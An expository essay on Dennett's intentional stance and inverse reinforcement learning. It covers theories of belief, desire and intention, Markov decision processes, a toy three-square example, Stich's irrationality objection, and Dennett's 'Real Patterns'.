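# The Intentional Stance and Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Attributing Goals Without Deciding Whether Intentions Are Real

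## Goals, intentions and behaviour

People often explain and predict behaviour by attributing goals, as when they say that a dog wants to go out or that a driver is trying to merge. The philosopher Daniel Dennett named this strategy the intentional stance, and held that it can work before anyone has established what is inside the system. In machine learning, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms use a similar strategy. They take a record of behaviour and return a reward function, a set of numbers that represents what the system was trying to achieve. In both cases the attribution may predict behaviour very well, but it is harder to say whether that success shows that the system really has the goal.

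The thermostat is the traditional simple example. An engineer can describe its mechanism, in which a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that starts the furnace. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett gives another description, which Dennett's stance permits. The thermostat closed the switch at noon because it perceived that the temperature was below 65 degrees and wanted it to be at 65. The two accounts agree about every movement of the switch. Someone who gives the second may be claiming that something in the thermostat deserves to be called a want, or only that talking about wants is a quick way to get the switch's movements right.

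Describing a thermostat in terms of wants saves no work, because its mechanism is so simple. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) considered the harder case of a program whose complete listing is available to the observer. In principle, the observer could work out everything the program will do by simulating it together with its surroundings, without using the word "belief". McCarthy still found reasons to ascribe beliefs and goals to the program. Its state at a given moment is usually hidden, even from someone who has the code, and the simulation might run a billion times too slowly. A description in terms of beliefs and goals may also support general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations would yield. Such a description also helps with repairs, because a programmer can diagnose a fault as a false belief before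 opening the code to find out how the program stores that belief and what produced it.

McCarthy calls these reasons epistemological because they concern the limits on what observers can find out and compute. They would hold whether or not the program had beliefs in some further sense. He separately holds that an ascription is legitimate, as opposed to useful, only if it expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person. This leaves the question open, because one then has to know what it expresses about a person. McCarthy also thought that ascribing mental qualities is perhaps never logically required, even for humans.

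### Belief, desire, goal and intention

Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define a belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. It need not involve reflection or doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) explains that someone who believes a falsehood has made a mistake, while someone who desires what is not the case has made no mistake of that kind. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Beliefs ought to match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it.

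Philosophers disagree about what a desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory ties desire to action. In the better version of this theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. If the definition left out belief, a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. But including belief means that nobody can infer a desire from behaviour alone. A man who expects rain takes an umbrella only if he also believes that umbrellas keep the water off and wants to stay dry. His neighbour, who also expects rain but likes getting wet, leaves the umbrella at home. Other theories define desire in terms of pleasure, of things appearing good, of where attention keeps going, or of what drives a certain kind of learning. A thermostat roughly satisfies the cruder action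 theory, which leaves out belief, but as far as anyone knows it feels no pleasure, so it would have no desires under the pleasure theory.

"Goal" is the loosest of these words. Philosophers class having a goal, such as world conquest, as a "pro attitude", along with craving gin and preferring mangoes to peaches, and they disagree about whether pro attitudes are one kind of mental state or many. In ordinary speech, a goal is often just the state of affairs that a system works towards. People talk about the goals of heating systems and football clubs without supposing that either has attitudes.

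Intention is much narrower. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argued that intentions are typically elements of the plans by which people coordinate their activities over time, and that no cluster of desires and beliefs amounts to one. His evidence is that rationality requires a consistency among intentions that it does not require among desires. He might want both to play basketball and to finish his paper today, knowing that he cannot do both, without being irrational. If he *intended* both, he would be open to criticism, because a plan that includes both cannot succeed. Intentions also settle matters that desires leave open. People often choose between two equally attractive options in advance and organise the rest of the day around the choice. On Bratman's later account, even a desire that outweighs all its rivals falls short of an intention, since it need not involve any commitment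 to act (summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention*, 2009).

One of Bratman's cases poses a problem for inferring intentions from movements. A player has two video games running, one under each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. She knows that the games are linked and that both shut down if both shots are about to land, so she cannot hit both targets. Each shot is difficult, so it still makes sense to try for both to improve her chances of hitting one. If she hits the first target by skill, then in Bratman's view she hit it intentionally but did not intend to hit it. If she had intended to hit it, by symmetry she would also have intended to hit the second, and the two intentions together would conflict with what she knew. Bratman concludes that she intended only to try for each. An observer who saw only her left hand would surely have reported an intention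 to hit the target. The philosopher Hugh McCann objected that Bratman's analysis multiplies intention-like states, but on either view her hand movements do not settle whether she intended to hit the target.

Researchers in artificial intelligence took up the distinction early. In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) built a formalism for artificial agents that distinguishes beliefs, goals, actions and intentions. They analysed intention by specifying when an agent can drop a goal.

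A reward function has no place for such conditions. It grades outcomes, and grades them by degree, which makes it a fair counterpart of desires of different strengths. Where two courses of action come out equal, the reward function leaves them equal, while an agent with an intention has already picked one. So a reward function is at best the counterpart of desire, and anyone who describes the output of IRL as the system's intention has added a commitment that the numbers do not contain. (The "intentional" in "intentional stance" is no help here. It comes from "intentionality", the philosophers' word for the way mental states are about things, and beliefs and desires have that feature as much as intentions do.)

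### Four positions on what an attribution claims

Realism about goals is the view that a goal attribution is true only if a suitable inner state exists. Instrumentalism is the view that goal attributions are tools for prediction and do not describe inner states. Interpretivism, also called interpretationism, is the view that to have a belief or desire is to be correctly interpretable as having it. Eliminativism is the view that there are no beliefs or desires, because the everyday psychology that posits them is a false theory.

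Dennett, in *True Believers*, uses a comparison to distinguish realism from interpretivism. For the realist, asking whether a person has a particular belief is like asking whether she has a particular virus. There is an internal fact of the matter, and observers can make educated guesses about it. For the interpretivist, it is more like asking whether she has style or talent. People who hold any of the four views can agree that the thermostat's owner predicts its behaviour correctly, but they disagree about what else, if anything, is true when she does.

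### The Markov decision process

An algorithm cannot work with "what is it after?" as it stands. It needs a formal model of the system's situation, and by far the most popular model in IRL, as Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report, is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts:

- a set of states, which are the situations the system can be in;
- a set of actions;
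- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action;
- a reward function, which in the simplest version gives a number for each state (other versions attach the number to an action in a state, or to the passage from one state to the next);
- a discount factor, here a number between 0 and 1, by which a reward shrinks for every step of delay.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

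A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward that the system can expect if it starts there and follows the policy from then on, with later rewards discounted. If *R* is the reward for a state, γ the discount factor and *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ the states in the order in which the system visits them, then

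*V*(*s*₀) = E[ *R*(*s*₀) + γ*R*(*s*₁) + γ²*R*(*s*₂) + … ]

where E is the average over whatever is left to chance. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on value in any state. An MDP can have several.

The reward of a state depends on that state alone, while its value also includes the rewards that follow. A state with no reward can therefore have a high value because it leads to a rewarded state. Philosophers similarly distinguish wanting something for its own sake from wanting it as a means, and the reward function corresponds to the first.

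In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives rewards and learns a policy that collects more of them. In IRL, an observer starts with the system's policy, or records of its behaviour, and the MDP without its reward function, then looks for the reward function that best explains what the system did. Most methods assume that the observed system acts optimally. An observer who makes this assumption and uses the true transition function is in effect also assuming that the system has correct beliefs about what its actions do.

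The word "reward" can mislead here, because the reward function is part of the observer's model. The observed system need not be receiving rewards or learning. Arora and Doshi accordingly write that IRL methods "ascribe" an MDP to the system and its surroundings, using McCarthy's verb. A goal stated in words is also hard to translate into numbers. In their example, a driver is on a congested freeway and another car is trying to merge. A designer might give the driver +1 for any action that reduces the difference in speed between the two cars near the junction and −1 for any that increases it. These rewards capture speed matching, but the merging car must also come in at a safe distance from the cars in front and behind, so the designer has to tune the numbers further before they represent "merge safely".

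### A system on three squares

A much smaller system can show most of what is difficult about inferring goals. It occupies one of three squares in a row (left, middle and right). At each step it moves left or right, and if it moves into a wall, it stays in place. The moves are deterministic, so the whole transition function fits in a small table.

| Square now | After a move left | After a move right |
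| --- | --- | --- |
| left | left | middle |
| middle | left | right |
| right | middle | right |

Reward depends only on the square the system occupies, so a reward function for this world is three numbers, one for each square. The discount factor is 0.9, so the reward for the present square counts in full, the reward one step later is multiplied by 0.9, the next by 0.81, and a reward ten steps away by about 0.35. With this discounting, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10.

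An observer watches the system for as long as she likes, starting it on each square in turn, and it always moves right. From the left square it goes to the middle and then to the right square, where it keeps pushing against the wall. Unlike most real observers, she knows the states, actions, transitions, discount factor and complete policy, and lacks only the three rewards.

The obvious interpretation is that the system wants to be on the right-hand square. A second observer might suggest that it wants to get away from the left-hand square and has no special interest in the right-hand one. A third, who has opened the casing and found a circuit that issues the command "right" regardless of the square, might doubt that the system wants anything.

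## How the intentional stance predicts behaviour

The observer who opened the casing of the three-square system can predict its next move from the circuit. The other two predict the same move from what they think the system wants. Dennett calls these approaches stances, and an observer can take any of them towards the same object. They differ in what she has to know beforehand and how much work she has to do. Dennett (1971) compared them in *Intentional Systems* using a chess-playing computer whose opponent wants to predict its next move.

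### Three ways to predict a chess computer

The opponent who takes the physical stance predicts the computer's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. She would need to know the state of every component and trace the effects of the incoming energy through the machine until it printed its reply. This would work in principle, but it involves far too many variables for anyone to do. Still, she can predict a breakdown only from the physical stance, and sometimes this takes almost no effort. For example, anyone can predict that an unplugged computer will not reply.

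From the design stance, a person predicts a chess computer's moves from what engineers designed its parts to do. She needs the program, and works through its instructions to see which move they produce. She can ignore what the machine is made of, but she has to assume that nothing breaks. She can also choose her level of detail. The smallest parts in her description might be transistors and switches, or whole routines that generate strategies and test their consequences. Dennett wrote that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict in this way.

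Someone using the intentional stance to predict a chess computer's move asks what the best move would be, given the rules and goals of chess and the information the computer has. She doesn't need to know its wiring or program, but she must assume that it works as designed and that the design is good enough to find the most rational move. If a flaw in the program made it play certain endings badly, her predictions for those endings would be wrong, while someone working from the program itself would correctly predict the bad moves.

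The prediction also depends on what she thinks the computer knows. Its best move may be different if it has information about her, such as that she cannot see four moves ahead or has a weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. Her prediction may be wrong because she misjudges this information, because the position has no single best move, or because she is worse at chess than the computer. The last is now normal, since chess programs outplay every human. To predict the computer's every move, she would have to be able to play as well as it does, but she can still predict with great confidence that it will win.

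In *True Believers*, Dennett points out that the stance is useful even when it does not predict the exact move in a chess game. A typical position allows very many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen have any merit. Likewise, nobody can predict exactly what a stock trader will buy, but someone who knows what he believes and wants may be very sure that he will not buy utilities today.

The three stances are compatible. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it. In 1971 Dennett thought it was a mistake to worry about whether the computer really has beliefs. The opponent would make the same calculation whether she called what she attributes to it "beliefs", "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots".

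### The four steps

*True Believers* sets out the method in four steps. An example from the 1971 paper makes them easier to follow. A mouse can see a cat waiting at a mousehole on its left and cheese at another on its right.

1. Treat the system as a rational agent. The observer assumes that the mouse will do what makes sense given its beliefs and desires.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. The mouse can see both holes, so it ought to believe that the cat is on the left and the cheese on the right.
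3. Work out what it ought to desire, on the same considerations. An animal that has to eat and stay alive ought to want the cheese and want to avoid the cat.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. The mouse will go right.

For the second step, Dennett's rule is to attribute to the system, as beliefs, all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. A guest at a party could work out the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers, but she will have no belief about it unless it interests her. Hardly anyone will believe a man who watched someone load a gun and then says he did not know it was loaded. False beliefs need a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the next bar stool is right that he seems to see one and that he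 is sitting in a bar. Dennett guesses that the rule covers more than nine-tenths of a person's beliefs, although he doubts that anyone could count them.

In the third step, the observer starts with a short list of basic desires, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adds desires for whatever the system believes to be the best means of satisfying them. This yields only fairly general desires. Dennett's example of a specific desire is one for a two-egg mushroom omelette with French bread and butter and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, which an observer could attribute only to a diner who had asked for it. The desires attributed to systems without language therefore remain general. Language can also make a desire look more precise than it was, as when a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many.

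The two steps depend on each other, because which truths are relevant to a system depends on its desires, and what it wants as a means to an end depends on its beliefs. Dennett accepted this circle in 1971 when he imagined arriving on a distant planet full of unfamiliar creatures. He anchored the attributions in the creatures' survival needs, the regularities in their behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed them well.

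The observer needs the first step to predict that the mouse will go right. She has to assume that it can infer "I had better not go left" from "there is a cat on the left" and "if there is a cat on the left, I had better not go left." Without that assumption, she could list any number of the mouse's beliefs and still be unable to rule out that it would do something stupid.

### Predicting from what a system should do

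Without examining what is in the mouse's head, the observer has worked out what a well-designed mouse should believe, want and do, and has assumed that this mouse will do it. In this sense, her method is normative. Dennett predicts, for example, that if a thousand American mathematicians were asked what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. The rest might mishear, misspeak or refuse to cooperate. The prediction comes from arithmetic and the assumption that mathematicians want to get the answer right. Dennett would make it just as confidently about Martians, if people could converse with them.

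Dennett concludes that the prediction's success can neither confirm nor disconfirm any particular account of the system's design, because the prediction doesn't rely on one. He calls intentional theory "vacuous as psychology", since it presupposes rationality and does not explain it. In his view, a theorist who describes one part of the brain as sending a message to another has taken out a loan of intelligence, because something must understand the message. The theorist must then find a mechanism that does the job without understanding anything. So by Dennett's account, an observer who predicts well from a goal has learned that the system behaves as a well-designed system with that goal would, but still has to find out how it does so.

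Dennett uses the intentional stance's predictions against the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who wanted to predict behaviour without mentioning beliefs or desires. Suppose an experimenter trains a mouse to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose for food, then moves the bar an inch farther away. If the training linked a stimulus to a set of movements, the mouse should take four steps and jab its nose into empty air. Anyone who thinks the mouse wants the food and believes the bar will produce it expects a fifth step. Dennett reports no trial of this kind and relies on his readers to share the expectation, but the example shows that the two descriptions of the training can lead to different predictions.

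A follower of Skinner could reply that the mouse has learned to produce the effect of lowering the bar, by whatever motions work. Dennett answers with the example of a man who has learned, through rewards, to press the button under the longer of two pictures. If the man then sees the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one line look longer than another, he will press the button under the line that *looks* longer. To predict this, the observer has to know what the man believes about the lines as well as how long they are.

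### The lectern, the thermostat and the human being

In 1971 Dennett advised using the intentional stance when there is reason to think a system's design is optimal and prediction from the physical or design stance looks impractical. *True Believers* tests the method on the lectern in the room where he was speaking. If the lectern is fully rational, believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, we would correctly predict that it will stay put.

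Suppose a speaker predicts that a lectern will stay where it is because it believes it is at the centre of civilisation and wants to remain there. The prediction comes true, but everyone in the room already knew that the lectern would stay put. Dennett also objects that the speaker chose the lectern's beliefs and desires to fit what it was going to do. Nothing about a lectern's needs or situation explains why it ought to want to be at the centre of civilisation, and a terror of moving would have fitted equally well. A goal attribution that merely agrees with the behaviour therefore has little in its favour. It has to let the observer make predictions that she could not already make.

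Similarly, the observer of the three-square system already has its complete policy, so saying that it wants to be on the right-hand square tells her nothing new about its moves. If someone added a fourth square at the right-hand end, attributing that desire would give her a new prediction, that the system would turn back after passing the old right-hand square. The observer who had seen the circuit would instead expect it to carry on to the new wall.

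The intentional stance is more useful for a thermostat than for the lectern, because a thermostat responds to its surroundings and someone who knows nothing about switches can use the stance to predict it. Engineers can predict it without the stance. Dennett at first allows the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and then removes most of their content. The device has no concept of heat or of a boiler. If someone connected the same mechanism to other sensors and controls, it could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. It "wants" only some quantity to be higher or lower, and its connections determine whether that quantity is the temperature of a room.

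Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. Engineers give it an eye that can recognise shivering occupants, an ear so people can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold when it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses its fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do, and so fewer other ways to interpret its states. A human being has so many connections to the world that in practice almost no substitution is possible. Dennett says a system can reach the point where only one interpretation is possible in practice, though others always remain possible in principle. He sees the difference between the thermostat and a person as one of degree, though a very large one.

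With people, the stance also gives predictions that nobody could get in another way. Suppose that the US Secretary of State announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB. Nothing like it had ever happened, yet Dennett could list dozens of dull and safe predictions. The President would confer with the Cabinet and relieve the Secretary of his duties, journalists would report it, and readers would write letters to the editors. No practical extension of physics or biology would predict that sequence. (Whether the stance thereby picks out something real is a further dispute.)

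Dennett argues that the stance works because of how the things it predicts were designed. Engineers made the thermostat so that people could understand and control it. Human beings are a product of evolution, which made them mostly believe and want what they ought to. He admits that this evolutionary explanation is "strikingly uninformative", because it leaves out how the machinery works. The explanation also assumes that evolution produces rational creatures, which the philosopher Stephen Stich did not accept.

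### Stich's objection from irrationality

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, objects that an ideally rational system would believe everything that follows from its beliefs and would never contradict itself, whereas people miss consequences of their beliefs and sometimes contradict themselves. Suppose an astronaut sets the controls wrongly and sends the craft into a spin. Perhaps the computer was down and he miscalculated the setting by hand, or perhaps he could see an asteroid through the window but forgot to allow for its gravity. Both explanations are ordinary, but neither would make sense if the astronaut were ideally rational.

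Desires are also a problem for the intentional stance. One of Stich's characters, Brown, collects spiders. They are worth nothing, he does not think them very pretty and he dislikes hot weather, but he arranges to spend his holiday hunting for a desert species in Nevada. It is hard to see why Brown *ought* to want that spider, so an observer who followed Dennett's third step strictly would not attribute the desire to him or predict the trip.

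In his 1971 paper, Dennett wrote that when a prediction about a person fails, the observer first revises her view of his information (perhaps he did not hear, or does not know English) or of how much weight he gives his goals. She questions his rationality only after that. If he remains unpredictable, she gives up the intentional stance and uses what she has learned about his patterns of response, as an asylum attendant does with a patient who obsessively resists every suggestion. Dennett thought that milder irrationality also leads away from the intentional stance. An observer could list, topic by topic, the inferences that an imperfect creature does and does not make, but her predictions would become increasingly cumbersome until she was in effect using the design stance.

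Stich replies that people do not behave like this. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich assumes that the boy is not yet very good at sums, not that he thinks quarters are worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. He attributes the mistake to the boy's reasoning, which on Dennett's account should be the last thing to question.

In a passage that Stich quotes, Dennett wrote that the presuppositions of intentional explanation put the prediction of lapses "in principle beyond its scope". He knew that people predict lapses all the time, as when a chess spectator says that a player will forget about the knight once his opponent moves the queen. Dennett treated such remarks as loose generalisations about human frailty, which would become design-stance or physical-stance predictions if anyone gave them rigorous support. This protects the intentional stance from the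 counterexamples, but it excludes predictions that people make quite successfully in terms of what others believe, want and forget. Stich adds that psychologists describe systematic errors of reasoning in the same terms, and that their work would become incoherent if only ideally rational systems had beliefs.

An appeal to evolution does not justify the assumption of rationality, because natural selection favours useful beliefs over true ones. Stich gives the example of an animal that falls ill after one meal and from then on treats every similar food as poisonous. Most of its beliefs about those foods may be false, but it will do very well if it has plenty of other food. Dennett could define "rational" as whatever selection favours, but an observer could then no longer use logic and decision theory to work out what the animal ought to believe. She would have to study its physiology, environment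 and history, which the stance was supposed to make unnecessary.

The more promising reply is to relax the ideal of perfect rationality. In *True Believers*, Dennett says that the observer starts from this ideal and "revises downward as circumstances dictate", though he sets the hard cases aside. Stich suggests that theorists could describe a range of imperfect systems, each with specified limits on memory or reasoning, and test which of them best predicts a given person's behaviour. Dennett had earlier had doubts about relaxing the ideal, and compared setting a permissible level of error to adding a chess rule that allows up to *k* illegal moves in a game. He later accepted that people use experience to correct their attributions, but insisted that all of this rests on a normative framework.

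The relaxed version can handle the boy at the lemonade stand, but only after someone has learned, by watching him or other children, that he is bad at sums. This is knowledge about how a particular kind of system works, which the intentional stance was meant to do without. The relaxed version also gives the observer more ways to explain what she sees. If the boy gives the wrong change, she can attribute it to his beliefs, his desires or his arithmetic, and she cannot tell which from a single mistake. Algorithms that infer rewards from imperfect behaviour face the same problem.

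Stich would drop the ideal of perfect rationality. He thinks that people measure others against themselves, and he supports this with the cases of two men who failed to prevent a disaster. Oscar, a safety engineer, had data that logically entailed an explosion was likely, but the proof needed a theorem that nobody discovered until six months after the accident. Otto had memorised the instruction to evacuate the building when the red light flashed. He was paying attention and saw it flash, but says it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. By the standard of perfect rationality, both men failed to draw a conclusion that followed from their beliefs. Yet almost everyone would excuse Oscar and suspect Otto of hiding something. This is good evidence that people don't judge others by perfect rationality. It also suggests that they do apply some standard, because they find it hard to believe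 that Otto had the relevant beliefs and desires but failed to make the simplest inference from them.

### What robot studies leave out

Dennett never defined this standard. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, quotes him: "What then do I say rationality is? I don't say." Two observers may therefore agree about everything a system believes and wants and still disagree about what it will do, because they calculate the most rational action differently.

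Datteri argues that attributing rationality is separate from attributing beliefs and desires. Suppose a robotic vacuum cleaner is low on charge and its docking station is in the kitchen. An observer using the intentional stance attributes to the robot a desire to recharge and a belief about where the station is, and predicts that it will act rationally and head for the kitchen. Another observer makes the same attributions but connects them to behaviour by a simple regularity, that the robot turns towards a room if it wants to recharge and believes the station is there. This observer does not need to ask whether the behaviour is rational, and could also suppose that the robot regularly commits a fallacy, such as concluding *a* whenever it believes *b* and "if *a*, then *b*".

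A researcher can also predict a system's behaviour without attributing mental states to it. In the method that the psychologist John Anderson called rational analysis, she specifies the system's goal, environment and computational limits, then predicts the behaviour that would be optimal. An IRL algorithm that assumes optimal behaviour is arguably closer to this method than to Dennett's, because it does not represent the system's beliefs separately.

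Datteri applies the distinction to experiments meant to test whether people adopt the intentional stance towards robots. Mandell and colleagues gradually morphed a human face into a robot's and asked participants how much each face seemed to have a mind, and whether its owner would feel pain after a fall. Marchesi and colleagues built the most developed questionnaire, with 34 scenarios in which a humanoid robot called iCub carries out simple activities. For each scenario, participants choose between a description in mental terms and one without. Datteri objects that such answers show whether people attribute mental states to the robot, but not whether they expect it to act rationally on those states, which the stance also requires.

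Whether people assume a machine is rational matters most when they have to decide what to do around it. A pedestrian may think that an approaching autonomous car wants to avoid hurting her and still wait at the kerb, because she suspects that it sometimes acts irrationally. A questionnaire about the car's desires would not reveal why she waited. Datteri shows that people could think about robots this way, but leaves it to experiments to establish how many do. Those experiments could draw on tasks that Gergely and colleagues devised outside robotics in the 1990s to study when people attribute rationality.

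## Whether attributed beliefs and desires are real

Experiments can establish whether people treat a robot as a rational agent, but not whether the robot has the beliefs and desires they attribute to it. Dennett's view of that further question is easy to misstate, because readers tend to run together three claims:

- An observer can use the intentional stance while leaving open whether the system really has the goals she attributes to it (the neutral claim).
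- There is nothing more to having a goal than being a system whose behaviour people can reliably predict from the stance (the interpretivist claim).
- Goals do not exist, and attributing them is useful in the way that a convenient falsehood can be useful (the fictionalist claim).

Someone who accepts the neutral claim can also accept either of the other two claims or neither, but not both, because the interpretivist claim implies that a sufficiently predictable system does have goals.

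### What Dennett held

Dennett made only the neutral claim when he discussed the chess computer in 1971. *True Believers* (1981) went much further, claiming that any system people can predict reliably and in great detail from the intentional stance is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". On this view, having a particular belief means being a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. Dennett calls his own claim perverse and presents it as both realist and interpretivist. He argues that belief is objective because whether the stance would work on a given system is an objective fact. But an observer can discern a belief only by taking the stance, and can confirm it only by seeing how well the stance works.

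Dennett did not make the fictionalist claim, although his vocabulary encouraged people to think he did. In the late 1970s he called his account instrumentalist, but by 1987 he regarded the word as a tactical error. He also compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points that nobody could find by taking an object apart. Dennett (1991) reports in *Real Patterns* that two philosophers made opposite complaints about the comparison. Peter Smith thought talk of centres of gravity was a useful simplification but strictly false, and that Dennett wanted more than this for beliefs. Fred Dretske thought centres of gravity were perfectly real.

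Dennett replies by inventing another abstract object, the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost. It exists in whatever sense a centre of gravity exists, but it is useless to science. He therefore sets aside whether abstract objects in general are real, and asks whether beliefs are as useful in describing the world as centres of gravity are. He calls his answer mild realism. At the end of the paper, he declines to classify this view as a sort of realism or a sort of instrumentalism, because he finds the view clearer than either label.

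In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett resolves part of the dispute by separating the question of whether an animal wants food from the question of whether it contains an item that is its desire for food. It may be true that the animal wants food even if the noun "desire" misleads people into looking for a thing. Bennett also thinks the word "stance" makes Dennett sound less of a realist than he is, since people are free to take whatever stance they like.

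### Bar codes and noise

*Real Patterns* offers a test for whether a pattern is real. Dennett starts with ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white dots, starting with black, so the rows together form five black bars. He calls this pattern "bar code" and prints it six times, with different amounts of random noise. The bars are almost perfect in the cleanest frame and can't be seen in the noisiest.

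Suppose someone has to describe one of these frames to a person who cannot see it. She can always give the colour of each dot in turn, which takes 900 bits at one per dot. Dennett calls this list the bit map. She may need fewer bits if she describes the bars and then lists the exceptions. Following the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, Dennett counts a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the bit map. If a shorter description exists, the data contain a real pattern, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

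The saving shrinks as the noise increases, and a short calculation shows by how much. If the noise flips each dot with probability *p*, the most efficient code needs on average about 900 × *H*(*p*) bits to record the exceptions, where

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

When the noise flips 1 per cent of the dots, the exceptions take about 73 bits. At 25 per cent, the level in two of Dennett's frames, they take about 730, so describing the bars still makes the message shorter. (Listing the position of each exception would take too many bits, because there are about 225 exceptions and each position takes ten bits.) At 50 per cent, the level in Dennett's noisiest frame, the exceptions alone take all 900 bits, so describing the bars makes the message longer, even though the program that printed the frame started from bars.

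Someone could name the six frames A to F and send a single letter, but only if the receiver already had copies of all six. A general system would need a different name for every possible arrangement of 900 dots, and the longest names would be as long as the bit map. The goals attributed to the lectern, which are tailored to fit its behavior, have a similar fault.

Observers still have a role in this account, although Dennett does not think that they create the patterns by noticing them. People notice the bars because their visual systems are good at detecting edges. If the same data were printed as a string of hexadecimal digits, they would probably notice no pattern, while creatures with other senses might see patterns where people see none. Observers also decide how much detail matters. They may count two frames with different exceptions as the same pattern, a bar code with 25 per cent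 noise, unless their purpose makes the exact exceptions important.

### Patterns in the Game of Life

Dennett then moves from pictures to behaviour, using the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. The game takes place on a grid of cells, each either on or off. A cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, it will be on at the next step, and otherwise it will be off. This rule is the whole physics of this world, so anyone who knows the current state of every cell can predict every future state perfectly.

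People who watch the game nevertheless soon start talking about objects larger than a single cell. A glider is a group of five cells that travels diagonally across the grid, changing shape as it goes. An eater is another group, which can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. Predicting with gliders and eaters saves a great deal of calculation, but the predictions can fail because stray debris can break these groups. This way of talking also introduces objects that move, whereas individual cells only switch on and off.

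In principle, someone could build a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, out of these parts. The writer William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing version would need about ten trillion cells. With cells a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across, and the pattern would look like a hazy glow from far enough away to see all of it. If the machine were playing chess, an observer who guessed this could work out White's best move and use it to predict the next configuration. Otherwise she would have to calculate the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. Her prediction could still fail if the program played badly or debris hit the machine.

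McCarthy's first reason for ascribing beliefs to a program was that its state is usually hidden. The intentional stance is very useful even in the Game of Life, where everything is visible. A sceptic could reply that the stance is useful there only because human observers calculate slowly.

### Two observers and the same data

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones bets that the dots follow a plain bar code pattern and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has found a further regularity in what Jones treats as noise. He is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, but his predictions take much more work. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones answers that he is getting just as rich, because his simpler method lets him make more bets. Dennett sides with neither. Engineers also accept some error for easier calculation when they use Newton's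 mechanics instead of Einstein's.

In this first case, Brown can predict everything that Jones can. Dennett's second case is more troubling because neither observer is simply more accurate. Jones and Brown now interpret a woman called Ella, and both can usually predict her actions. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones disagrees. If she does kill herself, Jones can attribute his mistake to noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted that she would order the steak rather than the lobster. Each is right in some of these disagreements, and neither can use his mistakes to improve his interpretation. Dennett concludes that there need not be any deeper fact that makes one of them right about what Ella really believed and wanted.

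Dennett agrees that a closer look at Ella in her last moments would have supported Brown, but says that an observer who examines such details has moved to the design or physical stance. He allows that an interpretation can be plainly wrong. Its defender may have to explain one failure after another with stories like Ella mistaking the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil. Still, his conclusion is hard to accept in a case this serious, and he gives no real example of such a stalemate. In *True Believers* he had called the possibility of radically different but equally good interpretations "practically negligible" for human beings. He credited McCarthy with an analogy to code-breaking, in which a longer coded message is less likely to have two unrelated solutions. By 1991 he was treating such interpretations as a genuine and stable possibility.

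Later writers have tried to narrow down which patterns should count. McAllister points out that empirical data exhibit many patterns, so scientists need a way to tell which are evidence of a phenomenon in the world. Millhouse (2021) proposes a test based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should be able to do the interpreting. An attribution that needed many special instructions would do badly on this test, so Millhouse's realism is stricter than Dennett's.

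The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* reports a proof that the optimal model for predicting a process is essentially unique in computational mechanics, a theory of pattern and prediction, but leaves open what this means for Dennett's view. The proof would not settle the bet on the dots, because Jones knowingly gives up accuracy to save effort.

### Davidson, Lewis, Fodor and Churchland

Donald Davidson's account of belief is close to Dennett's. He asked how an interpreter could understand a speaker without already knowing the speaker's language or beliefs, and called this radical interpretation. The interpreter begins with the sentences the speaker accepts as true and the circumstances in which the speaker accepts them, and has to assume that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent. Davidson accepted that several interpretations would fit equally well. He compared them to the Fahrenheit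 and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature without making temperature any less real.

Dennett thinks this comparison understates how much attributions can differ. Thermometers with different scales show the same temperature in different units, whereas Jones and Brown disagree about whether Ella will live. Similarly, observers who attribute different goals to the three-square system agree about its moves on those squares but could disagree about its moves on a longer row.

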